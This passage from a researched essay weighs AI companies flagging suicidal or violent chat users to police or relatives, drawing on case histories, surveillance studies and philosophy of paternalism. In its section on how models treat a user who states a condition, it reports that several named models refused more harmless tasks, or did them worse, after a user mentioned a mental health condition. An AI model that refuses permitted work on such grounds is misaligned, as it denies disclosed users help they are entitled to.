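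The child protection system also shows the danger of too many reports. Its tipline received more than 36 million in 2023, and researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which ones were urgent. Child exploitation material is illegal in itself, but a violent sentence may be a threat, a joke or a song lyric. A company that could be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, would probably report anything doubtful. The experts would then have to read millions of private conversations from people who had done nothing wrong.

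That system also doesn't require companies to search for anything. A law on threats that copied this feature could reward companies for not looking, while one that required searching would amount to compulsory surveillance.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects mainly to the surveillance. He argues that rules written for chatbots would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents, since nearly everything people write now passes through some company. He adds that people could face police investigations over private writing if the standard for reporting is low. He accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but thinks the company should be accountable for its process and for whether it followed it.

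He would first require companies to publish their escalation standards and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. If those standards proved too strict, the government could then set uniform ones. In an interview for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, he said a minister shouldn't have to meet executives to learn a company's safety policy.

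Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that ChatGPT conversations contain a vast amount of material that might suggest some kind of harm, some of it from people with mental health problems. Police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

Publishing standards is the easier reform to defend because it doesn't reduce users' privacy. It wouldn't by itself have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. But without it, legislators would have to choose a mandatory threshold not knowing how many people meet the current one, or how many of those were dangerous. Legislators could reasonably add a narrow duty to report explicit, imminent threats against identifiable people at the same time, since companies already claim to report such threats. A duty to report everyone who seems unstable is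 much harder to justify.

### What happens when help arrives uninvited

A welfare check is a visit by police or another service to see whether a person is safe. It may interrupt a suicide attempt, which can save the person's life in the long term because many suicidal crises pass. Richard Seiden followed up 515 people whom others had physically stopped from attempting suicide at one site between 1937 and 1971. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes when he published his results in 1978. However, someone had seen these people attempting suicide, which is much stronger evidence of danger than a flag on a conversation.

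Police sometimes injure or kill people during wellness checks. In January 2020, the boyfriend of Mona Wang, a nursing student in Kelowna, British Columbia, asked the police to check on her. Security video showed an officer dragging her along a hallway and stepping on her head, and the officer later pleaded guilty to assault. That June, an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, who was 26, after someone worried about her requested a check. The officer said she had approached him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him. In the US, *The Washington Post* counted 178 cases from 2019 to 2021 in which police shot and killed the person they had been called to help.

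These cases show that the worst outcome is possible, but the US has no national count of welfare checks from which to estimate how likely it is. The great majority of checks probably end without injury. But a visit can do harm even if nobody is shot, for example by frightening the person's children, letting the neighbors know that something is wrong, or leading to a hospital stay the person didn't want.

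Hospitals can keep a suicidal person safe for a while, but the period after discharge is dangerous. A 2017 review of 100 studies by Daniel Chung and colleagues found a suicide rate of 1,132 per 100,000 patients per year in the first three months after leaving a psychiatric hospital, or about one patient in 350 over those three months. People at high risk are more likely to be admitted, so this doesn't show that hospitals cause suicide.

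A study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes closer to isolating the effect of an involuntary stay. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) used the fact that some doctors commit patients more readily than others, and that chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees. For patients about whom doctors might disagree, commitment nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following three months, as well as the risk of a violent crime charge. The researchers suggest that a forced stay can cause people to lose their income or housing.

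The result comes from a single county and doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would commit. But borderline patients are the relevant group, because someone the police visit only because of a chatbot flag is likely to be one.

Other evidence is more mixed. Eric Ross and colleagues (2024) studied American veterans who had sought care for suicidal thoughts or attempts. They estimated that admission to a psychiatric hospital lowered the risk of a later attempt for 28 percent of the patients and raised it for 24 percent. Admission may therefore do a lot of good if doctors can tell which patients it would help, but a reviewer with only a transcript can hardly do that.

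Crisis lines have long disagreed about whether to send help without the caller's consent. Counselors at 988, the American suicide and crisis line, may do this as a last resort when they believe someone is in imminent danger. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, doesn't call emergency services without consent, partly because its callers may fear the police. Samaritans, in the UK and Ireland, also normally leaves the decision to the caller, but makes exceptions, such as when someone can no longer decide for themselves.

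Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) examined reports on 491 calls to the line that later became 988, all from people at imminent risk. Counselors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe on 76 percent of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 25 percent. The study couldn't show how many of these uninvited visits saved a life. Nobody seems to have compared deaths among people who call lines that send uninvited help and people who call lines that don't, and doing so would be difficult because different people call the two kinds of line.

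A counselor can at least talk to the caller before sending help, and may stay on the line until it arrives. A company that sent police to Nadia after reading her transcript would do so without talking to her first.

### Facebook's suicide-detection program

In 2017 Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicidal thinking in posts and live videos. The software also used friends' comments, such as "Are you ok?", as signals. Human reviewers then checked what it flagged and could show the user support options or contact the emergency services, even if the user had not asked for help. Facebook introduced the program in most of the world that November but left out the EU, which has stricter privacy law.

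At the launch, Facebook announced that its detection had led to more than 100 wellness checks in the previous month. A year later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people "who needed help" over the past year. That is almost ten people a day, or fewer than two a year per million users.

Neither figure shows how many of those people were in danger, how many wanted the visit or how many were alive a year later. Natasha Singer described one case in Ohio in *The New York Times* in 2018. After Facebook called about a woman's post, a police officer found her, and she denied having suicidal thoughts. He told her that she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. The officer may have been right to doubt her, since people often hide such thoughts. But a count of people reached would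 include her whether the visit saved her life or only humiliated her.

In a 2019 article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Ian Barnett and John Torous called for more transparency about Facebook's program. A hospital that introduced a new way of deciding whom to admit would normally have to study the results, but Facebook was sending police to people's homes around the world without having published comparable evidence.

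An assistant could lead to far more police visits. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If OpenAI sent police to one in a thousand of them, that would be about 62,000 visits a year, roughly 18 times Facebook's figure. Friends can see a Facebook post and may already have called for help, but often nobody else has seen a ChatGPT conversation. A warning from OpenAI is therefore more valuable, but also more of a betrayal if the user had counted on privacy.

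### Why some mistakes make news

When a company misses an attacker, the public hears about it. Reporters discover that the company had flagged the user, ministers summon executives, and victims' lawyers obtain the chat logs. A needless police visit is usually recorded in a short report, and the person visited usually doesn't want to discuss it. To complain publicly, they would have to reveal that a company had thought they were suicidal or dangerous. They may not know that a chatbot prompted the visit.

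A successful intervention is often invisible too. If police had visited Van Rootselaar in June 2025 and she had never attacked anyone, nobody would know what they had prevented, and the visit might have looked like an overreaction to violent fiction. The public record therefore understates both the benefits and the harms of reporting. When a chatbot's warning could have helped prevent a suicide but none was given, the failure is only sometimes visible, because the family may not learn what the person had told the chatbot unless someone thinks to look, as Sophie Rottenberg's family did five months after her death.

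Companies have a strong incentive to respond to errors that people can see. A missed attack can lead to dozens of lawsuits, while someone who has had an unnecessary visit may struggle to show any loss that a court would compensate. After a disaster, a company will therefore tend to lower its threshold for acting on a flag, even if the old one was about right. OpenAI's new criteria may well be an improvement, but one terrible case can't establish that, because it doesn't show how many harmless people also meet them.

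Geist's annual counts would expose part of the problem, but the number of referrals alone would have the same weakness as Facebook's 3,500. A company would also need to ask the police what they found, and report how many people were in danger, how many were not, and how many were injured, arrested or hospitalized against their will. It could have an independent researcher later ask a sample of those people, with their permission, whether they were glad someone had called.

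## How being watched and labelled affects users

Even if an assistant infers distress correctly, tells nobody and loses no data, users may be worse off because knowing they could be monitored leads them to hide their distress. Suppose Nadia has read that companies scan chats for signs of suicide. She types "Honestly, they'd all manage better without me," then deletes it and asks only about her shift, so she misses help that the message might have brought her.

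### Why people who expect a report say less

If people fear what will happen when they admit to suicidal thoughts, fewer will admit to them. A system that looks for signs of crisis in order to report them may therefore lead some people to hide those signs.

Suppose 1,000 people would tell an assistant that they are in crisis, and a classifier catches 900 of them. The company then starts calling users' relatives, and 30 percent of the 1,000 stop telling the assistant. Of the 700 who still do, the classifier catches 630. The company's own tests wouldn't reveal the loss, because the classifier still catches 90 percent of the people who tell the assistant.

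The 300 who go quiet also lose whatever comfort or advice the assistant would have given them. Let r be the average benefit of an ordinary supportive reply, and e the average extra benefit of the alerts to people who keep talking. The alerts help people in crisis overall only if the share who go quiet is below e/(r + e). That limit is one in three if alerts add half as much benefit as the reply itself, and 90 percent if they add nine times as much. Self-censorship therefore doesn't by itself show that alerts are a bad policy, but nobody can properly defend them without knowing how common it is.

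### Evidence from laboratories, clinics and Wikipedia

The best-known experiment on this question is the virtual-human interview that Peart and colleagues describe, which Gale Lucas and colleagues published in 2014. In the study, 239 adults came to a laboratory at the University of Southern California for a simulated clinic appointment with an on-screen character (Hatmaker, *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*). Participants who thought no person was controlling the character were more open, which the researchers attributed to "the sense that no one is observing or judging" (Pacific Standard, *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*).

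Telling users that staff may read flagged chats could weaken that sense. But the participants weren't in a crisis, and the imagined observer couldn't send anyone to their homes, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect would be for users of an AI assistant.

Other experiments had different results. *Digital Confessions*, with 286 participants, found no difference in how intimate people considered their disclosures to a chatbot and to a human. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, participants wrote longer answers to a chatbot introduced as human, although most suspected it was a machine. These results are compatible with Lucas's if people like a listener who seems human but dislike having an observer. That is a guess, and the studies also differed in their subjects and methods.

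Clinical research deals more directly with fear of consequences. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports surveys of two groups of Americans, 4,510 people in all. Of those who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 38 percent in one group and 37 percent in the other had hidden them from a clinician. Among people who had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault, more than 70 percent gave embarrassment as a reason, and more than half said they didn't want to be judged or lectured. People may well feel much less of that embarrassment with an assistant, as long as they believe no one else will see the conversation.

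People also commonly fear what will happen if they disclose suicidal thoughts. *When the clinician becomes the manager* (Strobel, 2026) cites a study of psychotherapy clients who had concealed such thoughts. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a study of people who had talked to a family doctor about suicide, one patient worried about being unable to "decide who gets to know".

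Strobel argues that patients who feel controlled may keep attending and even complete a safety plan while hiding their intentions. He offers this as a prediction for others to test. If he is right, a company cannot assume that users trust its assistant just because they keep chatting with it.

The largest study of online surveillance looked at what people read, not what they confided. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. He chose articles using a list of terrorism-related terms from the Department of Homeland Security and compared their traffic over 32 months. Average monthly views fell by 526,614, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

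Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* puts the drop in reading about terrorism at 20 percent, while Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where Penney was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30 percent. Either drop is large for a legal activity. Readers may also have lost interest in terrorism for other reasons, but Penney found an immediate decline, which fits a reaction to the surveillance news better than a slow loss of interest.

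None of these studies tested how an assistant's users would behave. A company could randomly assign volunteers to different policies for handling flags, tell each group accurately what happens after a flag, and compare what they disclose over the following months. Without such an experiment, it is reasonable to believe that alerts make some people disclose less, but not to estimate how many.

### What users believe protects their chats

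Some people may speak freely to assistants because they misunderstand the privacy rules. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it. Seven participants wrongly believed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA protected their chats. One assumed that the terms she had accepted promised this protection somewhere. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies store or use what they type, and 13 had never read a privacy policy.

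Ten of the 21 people withheld or disguised details to protect themselves. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of "a 65-year-old woman in a book". This is a sensible precaution, but it makes a real disclosure look like fiction, and classifiers already find the two hard to tell apart. Users can therefore weaken detection while still talking to the chatbot about their troubles. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, describes similar attempts to avoid direct disclosures.

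The other 11 took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought resistance was pointless, and seven accepted possible harm in return for immediate relief. Accepting such a risk may be common. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that many people discuss mental health and other sensitive subjects with ChatGPT even though they doubt the data will stay private.

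Explaining the real rules might make some of these people more guarded, so a company that wants to detect crises has a reason to keep the explanation vague. Doing so would be wrong, because a user who confides in the belief that the law protects her hasn't agreed to the monitoring, however useful her candor is.

Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many people learned of OpenAI's monitoring from its August 2025 statement about police referrals, in the middle of a long post about mental health. Critics doubted that the police would help someone in a crisis and expected the scanning to expand. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defense lawyers often write about crimes. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, thought the policy was the predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell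 users did.

The article collects angry posts, so it can't show how most users felt. ChatGPT's audience kept growing over the following months, so a mass departure is unlikely. However, people can stop telling an assistant how they feel and still use it for practical tasks such as finding recipes.

### Samaritans Radar

The helpline charity Samaritans faced these objections when it launched its app Radar on October 29, 2014. A 2013 study had found an association between suicide rates and the rate of tweets from people who seemed to be at risk, and the charity hoped to give Twitter users a second chance to notice a friend's distress. Anyone could sign up to monitor the accounts they followed. The app searched for phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone", BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber and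 included guidance on offering support.

The app monitored people without their consent. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they had heard of the app. It also couldn't distinguish friends from bullies, so someone who followed a person in order to torment them would receive an email when that person was at their lowest.

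Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems, who used Twitter to find support from one another. They feared that monitoring would lead people to censor their tweets. The organizers of the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* claimed that the app, which was meant to find people in distress, was also discouraging some people from phoning the charity's helpline in a crisis.

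Samaritans suspended the app on November 7, apologized a week later and closed it permanently on March 10, 2015. The charity accepts that it should have consulted more widely. The app was not public long enough to show how many tweets or calls it prevented, and the claims about self-censorship are based on what people told the charity and its critics. Better accuracy or security would not have answered the main complaint, because the tweets were already public and some alerts were presumably correct.

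Chats with an assistant are private, so users have more to lose than the people Radar monitored. But a company can decide who receives an alert, whereas Radar alerted any follower who had signed up.

### What a label does to a person

A mental-health label can change how others interpret ordinary behavior. *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* reports on focus groups with Twitter users, including a man with depression whose relatives responded to a bad mood by asking, "Have you taken your meds?" He may have had a good reason to be annoyed, but his family could more easily blame the depression. The same could happen to Nadia if her sister learned of a flag and then took every complaint about the ward as a symptom.

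Other people may also avoid someone who has been labelled. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) cites decades of research on the belief that people with mental illness are dangerous and on the wish to keep away from them. Accurate labels can also cause this harm. A manager who learns that an employee has been suicidal may stop giving her difficult work, even if she is doing it well.

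People can also apply a label to themselves, which researchers call self-stigma. People who already think they are a nuisance are particularly at risk. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI, which 62 percent gave, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. If Nadia had confided in an assistant for that reason, an alarmed phone call from her sister could seem to confirm that she was a burden. It could also show her that her sister cared. Nobody seems to have studied which reaction is more common after a flag.

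A diagnosis can be a relief because it may explain what is wrong and lead to treatment, but an assistant's flag does neither by itself. An assistant can also make it easier for people to disclose distress without making them less ashamed of it. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* adds that people may tell an AI about their distress while still hiding it from everyone else.

### How models treat a user who states a condition

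Research that Yildirim cites has found that language models can reproduce the stigma in the text they learn from. Yildirim tested whether this affects the help a user receives. The experiment used 176 tasks for AI agents, including harmless versions of tasks from a test of misuse. In one condition, the model received only the task. In another, the user first introduced themselves as a project coordinator who liked reading, films and travel. In a third, the same introduction ended with "I have a mental health condition."

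Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of the harmless tasks without an introduction, 38.1 percent with one, and 46.0 percent with one that included the condition. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 19.3, 27.8 and 32.4 percent. The quality of GPT-5.2's work also fell, with its average score dropping from 62.3 percent without an introduction to 55.7 with one and 51.9 with the condition. GPT-5 mini's score hardly changed.

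For Opus, the remarks about work and hobbies led to about 18 more refusals in 176 tasks, and adding one sentence about mental health led to about 14 more. Much of the increase therefore had nothing to do with mental health. The effect of the mental health sentence was modest overall and not always statistically significant. Still, in a small follow-up with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

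Yildirim doesn't conclude that stigma was the cause. The models may have treated the sentence as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful, or the words may have triggered a safety filter. A user with a harmless task gets the same refusal whatever the cause. All these models have since been replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

Treating people differently after a disclosure can be fair. An assistant should mention professional help to someone who describes severe depression, but may not need to for someone who mentions a bad day. For *Please Reach Out*, Rosellini and Mueller (2026) wrote 840 disclosures covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, and gave them to eight models. The type of symptom affected whether each model referred people to a mental health professional, another health care provider or a helpline.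 Such differences are defensible if they match what the person needs, but refusing to organize someone's calendar because they have an unspecified condition doesn't meet any need.

A refusal can also hurt more when it follows a disclosure. Tang and Qian (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including users and mental health professionals. They found that the experience of a refusal begins with the user's expectations and continues after the conversation. Someone who has confided in an assistant for weeks may take a stock refusal as a rejection.

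In all these experiments, the user had stated the condition. The effect is less clear when an assistant has only inferred a condition, or carries it over in a note such as a safety summary. Yildirim designed the sentence to resemble an entry in an assistant's memory, so a similar effect is possible.

### Who wants an assistant to notice

Many people would like their depression to be noticed, even by a machine. In the Twitter focus groups, several participants thought that identifying people with depression could help them get care, because friends ignore the signs. One man admitted that he unfollows people who post vaguely about how terrible their lives are.

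Surveys of the general public have had mixed results. In August 2025, Iris Telehealth, a company that provides remote mental health care, surveyed 1,000 Americans. *New Survey Americans Surprisingly Open to AI Mental Health Monitoring* reports that 49 percent would allow AI to monitor them for early signs of a crisis, though the company has an interest in that answer. In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, respondents saw benefits in analyzing Facebook posts for depression, but on balance they didn't think these outweighed the risk to privacy.

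People also want different things from human involvement. In the Iris survey, 73 percent wanted humans to make the final decisions about care, while respondents in the Facebook study were least comfortable with a human analyzing their posts. A company can't fully satisfy both wishes, because a person who decides what to do about a flag usually has to read the conversation first.

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 people, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Participants gave crisis detection an average importance rating of 4.16 out of 5, slightly below the 4.34 they gave honesty about the limits of privacy. They also ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about suicide. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Connecting the person to a human immediately was the first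 choice of 22 percent and the last choice of 25 percent.

The researchers then scored how strongly each participant preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3, with positive numbers favoring resources or a handoff. The score averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk, such as self-harm or a hospital stay. The people most likely to trigger an alert therefore had the weakest preference for resources or a handoff, though they were close to neutral on average, not opposed.

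These answers are about an imagined disclosure, and people may want something else in an actual crisis. Some of their reluctance has practical causes that a better-worded alert wouldn't remove. One in five participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if she went into the hospital.

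## When it is justified to protect adults against their own choices

The woman caring for her husband had a sensible reason not to tell a professional how she felt. If an assistant had alerted someone anyway, its maker would have put its own view of what was good for her above hers. Philosophers call this paternalism. Most accept it in some cases but disagree about which.

### From Mill's bridge to the nudge

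John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. If someone's conduct endangers nobody else, others may advise, persuade or avoid them, but may not force them to stop.

Mill's best-known example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge only might collapse, Mill would warn the man and let him decide, since only he knows how much the crossing matters to him. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

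Mill's bridge example supports less interference by an assistant than it may seem to. An assistant is already talking to the user, so it nearly always has time to warn them. A suicidal user may fully understand the danger, so the company can't claim that stopping them helps them do what they want. Any case for stopping them has to rest on Mill's exception for people who can't think clearly.

Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, because people know their own lives better than officials do. This is a factual claim and will sometimes be false. The other is that choosing for oneself is part of being a person, and has value even when the choice is foolish. But Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that would end their freedom to choose. Dworkin derives a narrow principle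 from this exception, that paternalism is permitted when it preserves a wider range of later choices. Suicide ends all later choices, so even someone who values autonomy highly has a reason to want it delayed.

Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exception in *Harm to Self* (1986) by asking whether a choice is voluntary enough to deserve respect. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepts interference with self-harming conduct that is not substantially voluntary, but thinks harm to oneself is never a good reason to criminalize substantially voluntary conduct. This position, called soft paternalism, allows interference only with choices that may be uninformed, coerced or made without capacity, while hard paternalism also allows overriding informed and voluntary ones.

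This distinction is easy to abuse. Anyone who thinks that no sane person would make a certain choice can call every such choice involuntary. The test therefore has to examine how a person decides as well as what they decide. Some philosophers also doubt that Feinberg's limit is in the right place. Russ Shafer-Landau was once convinced by Feinberg's case, but writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that he has become less sure.

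Dworkin's test is whether fully rational people would agree to a restriction in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or overwhelmed. He compares such an agreement to insurance against far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions. He thinks rational people would reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept an enforced waiting period. He also imagines a board that would have to talk to the person considering suicide but could not forbid it. If no practical arrangement could be found, he thinks there might have to be no restriction.

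Odysseus consented when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Dworkin relies instead on the imagined consent of rational people, and a company could too easily imagine that its users would agree to whatever it already does. Dworkin therefore requires those who want to interfere to show how serious and likely the harm is, and to use the least restrictive means that would work, even if it costs more.

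In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food first in the line, and if customers take more of whatever comes first, the director may as well start with fruit and salad. Customers can still have dessert. Thaler and Sunstein later called this kind of influence a nudge, which must be "easy and cheap to avoid" under the definition quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016). An assistant is in a similar position because it has to answer a sad message in some tone.

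But a nudge can change what people do without giving them a reason. A sign about sugar gives customers information they can consider and perhaps reject, but the order of the dishes may change what they choose without their noticing. The freedom to opt out is worth little to people who don't know that anything is influencing them, although these customers can at least see how the food is arranged. An essay in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, argues that when supporters of such policies present paternalism as inevitable, they exploit people's tendency to accept a situation as it is described to them.

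### Decision-making capacity in medicine and law

Doctors and courts need a more definite test than "voluntary enough", so they ask whether a person has decision-making capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that most theorists require: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to one's own life, reasoning about the options and communicating a choice. In one case, surgeons told an elderly woman with gangrene that she might die unless they amputated her feet. She could repeat this, but she kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. She seemed to understand the facts without appreciating that they applied to her.

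Capacity applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A patient who can't follow the details of an operation may still be able to choose who should visit, and someone drowsy from medication may think clearly a few hours later. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that people have capacity unless someone establishes otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Neither an unwise decision nor a medical condition is enough to show that a person lacks capacity. Before treating someone as unable to make a decision, others must take all practicable steps to help them make it.

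A diagnosis is a reason to assess whether someone can make their own decisions, but it doesn't prove that they can't. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review of 30 publications, includes evidence that people with these disorders can retain the capacity to decide about treatment even while in the hospital.

Ethicists disagree about whether the standard for decision-making ability should rise with the stakes. Some would require more ability to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it, because a mistaken refusal is worse. Critics reply that ability doesn't change with the consequences, just as a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten is no less skilled when her place at chef school depends on it. If the stricter standard is right, it would surely apply to suicide, and more people in crisis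 would fail to meet it.

A suicidal-intent classifier's score depends mainly on what someone seems to feel or want, whereas a capacity assessment examines how they reach a decision, so the score doesn't measure capacity. Two people could type the same sentence about wanting to die, one after months of careful thought and the other while delirious, and get the same score. A label such as "possible mania" is at best a guess at a diagnosis, and even a confirmed diagnosis would not prove a lack of capacity.

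In her first message, Nadia recognized that not having slept made her useless on the ward, and she asked for help swapping her shift. She seems to have reasoned well about that decision, but the same words could raise her score for distress.

A language model could do more than a classifier by presenting users with the questions a clinician would ask. It would first need information about which decision it was assessing. Its maker would also have to show that its results matched those of trained assessors, including for people in a crisis.

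### The argument for intervening

Someone who accepts only soft paternalism can still argue for intervention, because people in a suicidal crisis may temporarily lack capacity:

1. Suicidal crises are often brief.
2. People's judgment is often impaired during a crisis.
3. Most people who survive a crisis do not later die by suicide.
4. Light interference costs people little.
5. An assistant may therefore interfere lightly when a user seems to be in a suicidal crisis, without first obtaining consent.

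There is good evidence that the most intense periods of suicidal desire are brief. In a study described in Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023), 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts answered questions on an app over 42 days. The researchers estimated in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) that periods of severe suicidal desire lasted 1.4 hours. With less frequent questions, which miss short changes, the estimate would have been 9.5 hours.

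People can also attempt suicide soon after deciding to. Means Matter's *When?* cites a study of people who nearly died in a suicide attempt, in which 24 percent had acted within five minutes of deciding to and another 47 percent within an hour.

However, a brief suicidal crisis may be part of a much longer process, so getting someone through one night is worthwhile but may not be enough. *The forever decision* (2024), based on interviews with survivors, found that the process often spans years. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* holds that people who die by suicide have premeditated it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. Sophie Rottenberg described a plan to ChatGPT three months before her death.

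The evidence on impaired judgment is weaker. *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a standard capacity interview with 60 inpatients with depression. Understanding was impaired in 60 percent of them, reasoning in 53 percent and appreciation in 30 percent. The 33 patients who had attempted suicide scored lower than the others on all four abilities the interview measures. For every ability except understanding, the difference remained clear after the researchers accounted for the severity of depression.

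Those attempts could have happened years earlier, so the study doesn't show how well people reason during a crisis. The same psychiatrist recorded each patient's history of attempts and assessed their capacity, so knowing the history could have influenced the scores. Earlier studies of depressed patients found anything from no impairment to impairment in about 30 percent of patients.

Pavlou, Efstathiou and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making competence in patients with depression and a history of suicide attempt*, call poor decision-making one of the most consistent deficits in people with a history of suicidality. But *When to quit* finds mixed evidence for the popular idea that suicidal people give too much weight to immediate relief. Impairment can also be hard to notice. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025), in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*,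 warn hospital doctors that a patient who is alert and oriented may still have seriously impaired capacity. It is therefore reasonable to suspect, but not to assume, that a suicidal user's decision-making is impaired.

Seiden's follow-up of people who had been stopped from attempting suicide supports the claim about survival. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of psychiatric patients followed for about five years on average. Of those classified as high-risk, 5.5 percent died by suicide, compared with 0.9 percent of the others.

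These figures support intervention because a person who gets through a crisis will probably go on living. But they imply that most people classified as high-risk would have survived without being rescued, so they are a poor justification for treating everyone in that group harshly. The figures also don't measure how many people were glad that someone had intervened.

The brevity of a crisis is a good reason to intervene quickly, but it also makes it nearly impossible to know who needs a drastic intervention. Teismann and colleagues estimated that, for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, a typical risk assessment would produce about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction of suicide within a year, and about 4,600 for every correct prediction of suicide within a day.

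Dworkin's example of a trivial restriction is requiring people to wear seat belts, which greatly reduces a serious danger and doesn't stop anyone from driving. Showing a helpline number or asking a direct question is a similarly minor interference. The argument also supports briefly withholding dangerous information. It doesn't support sending the police or calling a relative, because neither is minor. It also doesn't support keeping a record for years, because the crisis doesn't last that long.

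Supporters of stronger measures need a different argument, and Teismann and colleagues describe one based on precaution. Doctors treat severe chest pain as an emergency without knowing which patients would die, and they could treat severe suicidal thoughts the same way without predicting suicide. This reasoning justifies offering more care to people in greater distress. But Teismann and colleagues accept that using severity alone to decide on forced hospitalization raises much the same ethical problems as using predicted risk.

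### The argument against intervention by a company

An opponent could accept that suicidal crises are brief and impair judgment, and still object that a company should not be the one to intervene. A company that has only a transcript and has never met the user knows much less about them than a clinician knows about a patient. Few others who make decisions about someone's mental health are as far removed from that person. Mill warned that society relies on general presumptions when it interferes, and may misapply them to an individual even when they are right. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, calls this the argument from "paternalistic distance" and counts it among the four strongest objections to his view.

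A company also lacks a clinician's relationship with the person and much of a clinician's accountability. A psychiatrist who upsets a patient can explain the decision at the next appointment. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a carer who acts without consent only if the carer took reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacked capacity, and reasonably believed that the person lacked it and that the act was in the person's best interests. A company that relied only on a classifier score would not meet that standard.

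The company also wants to limit its own liability, so its judgment of what is good for a user isn't impartial. Mill thought it could be justified to restrict sellers who profit from encouraging others' bad habits. His argument would support rules against designing a chatbot to make lonely users dependent on it, but it wouldn't give the company any more authority over those users.

Mistakes do more harm at scale. A psychiatrist who follows a bad rule harms some of their own patients, but a company can apply one overnight to hundreds of millions of people, in countries with very different police forces and hospitals.

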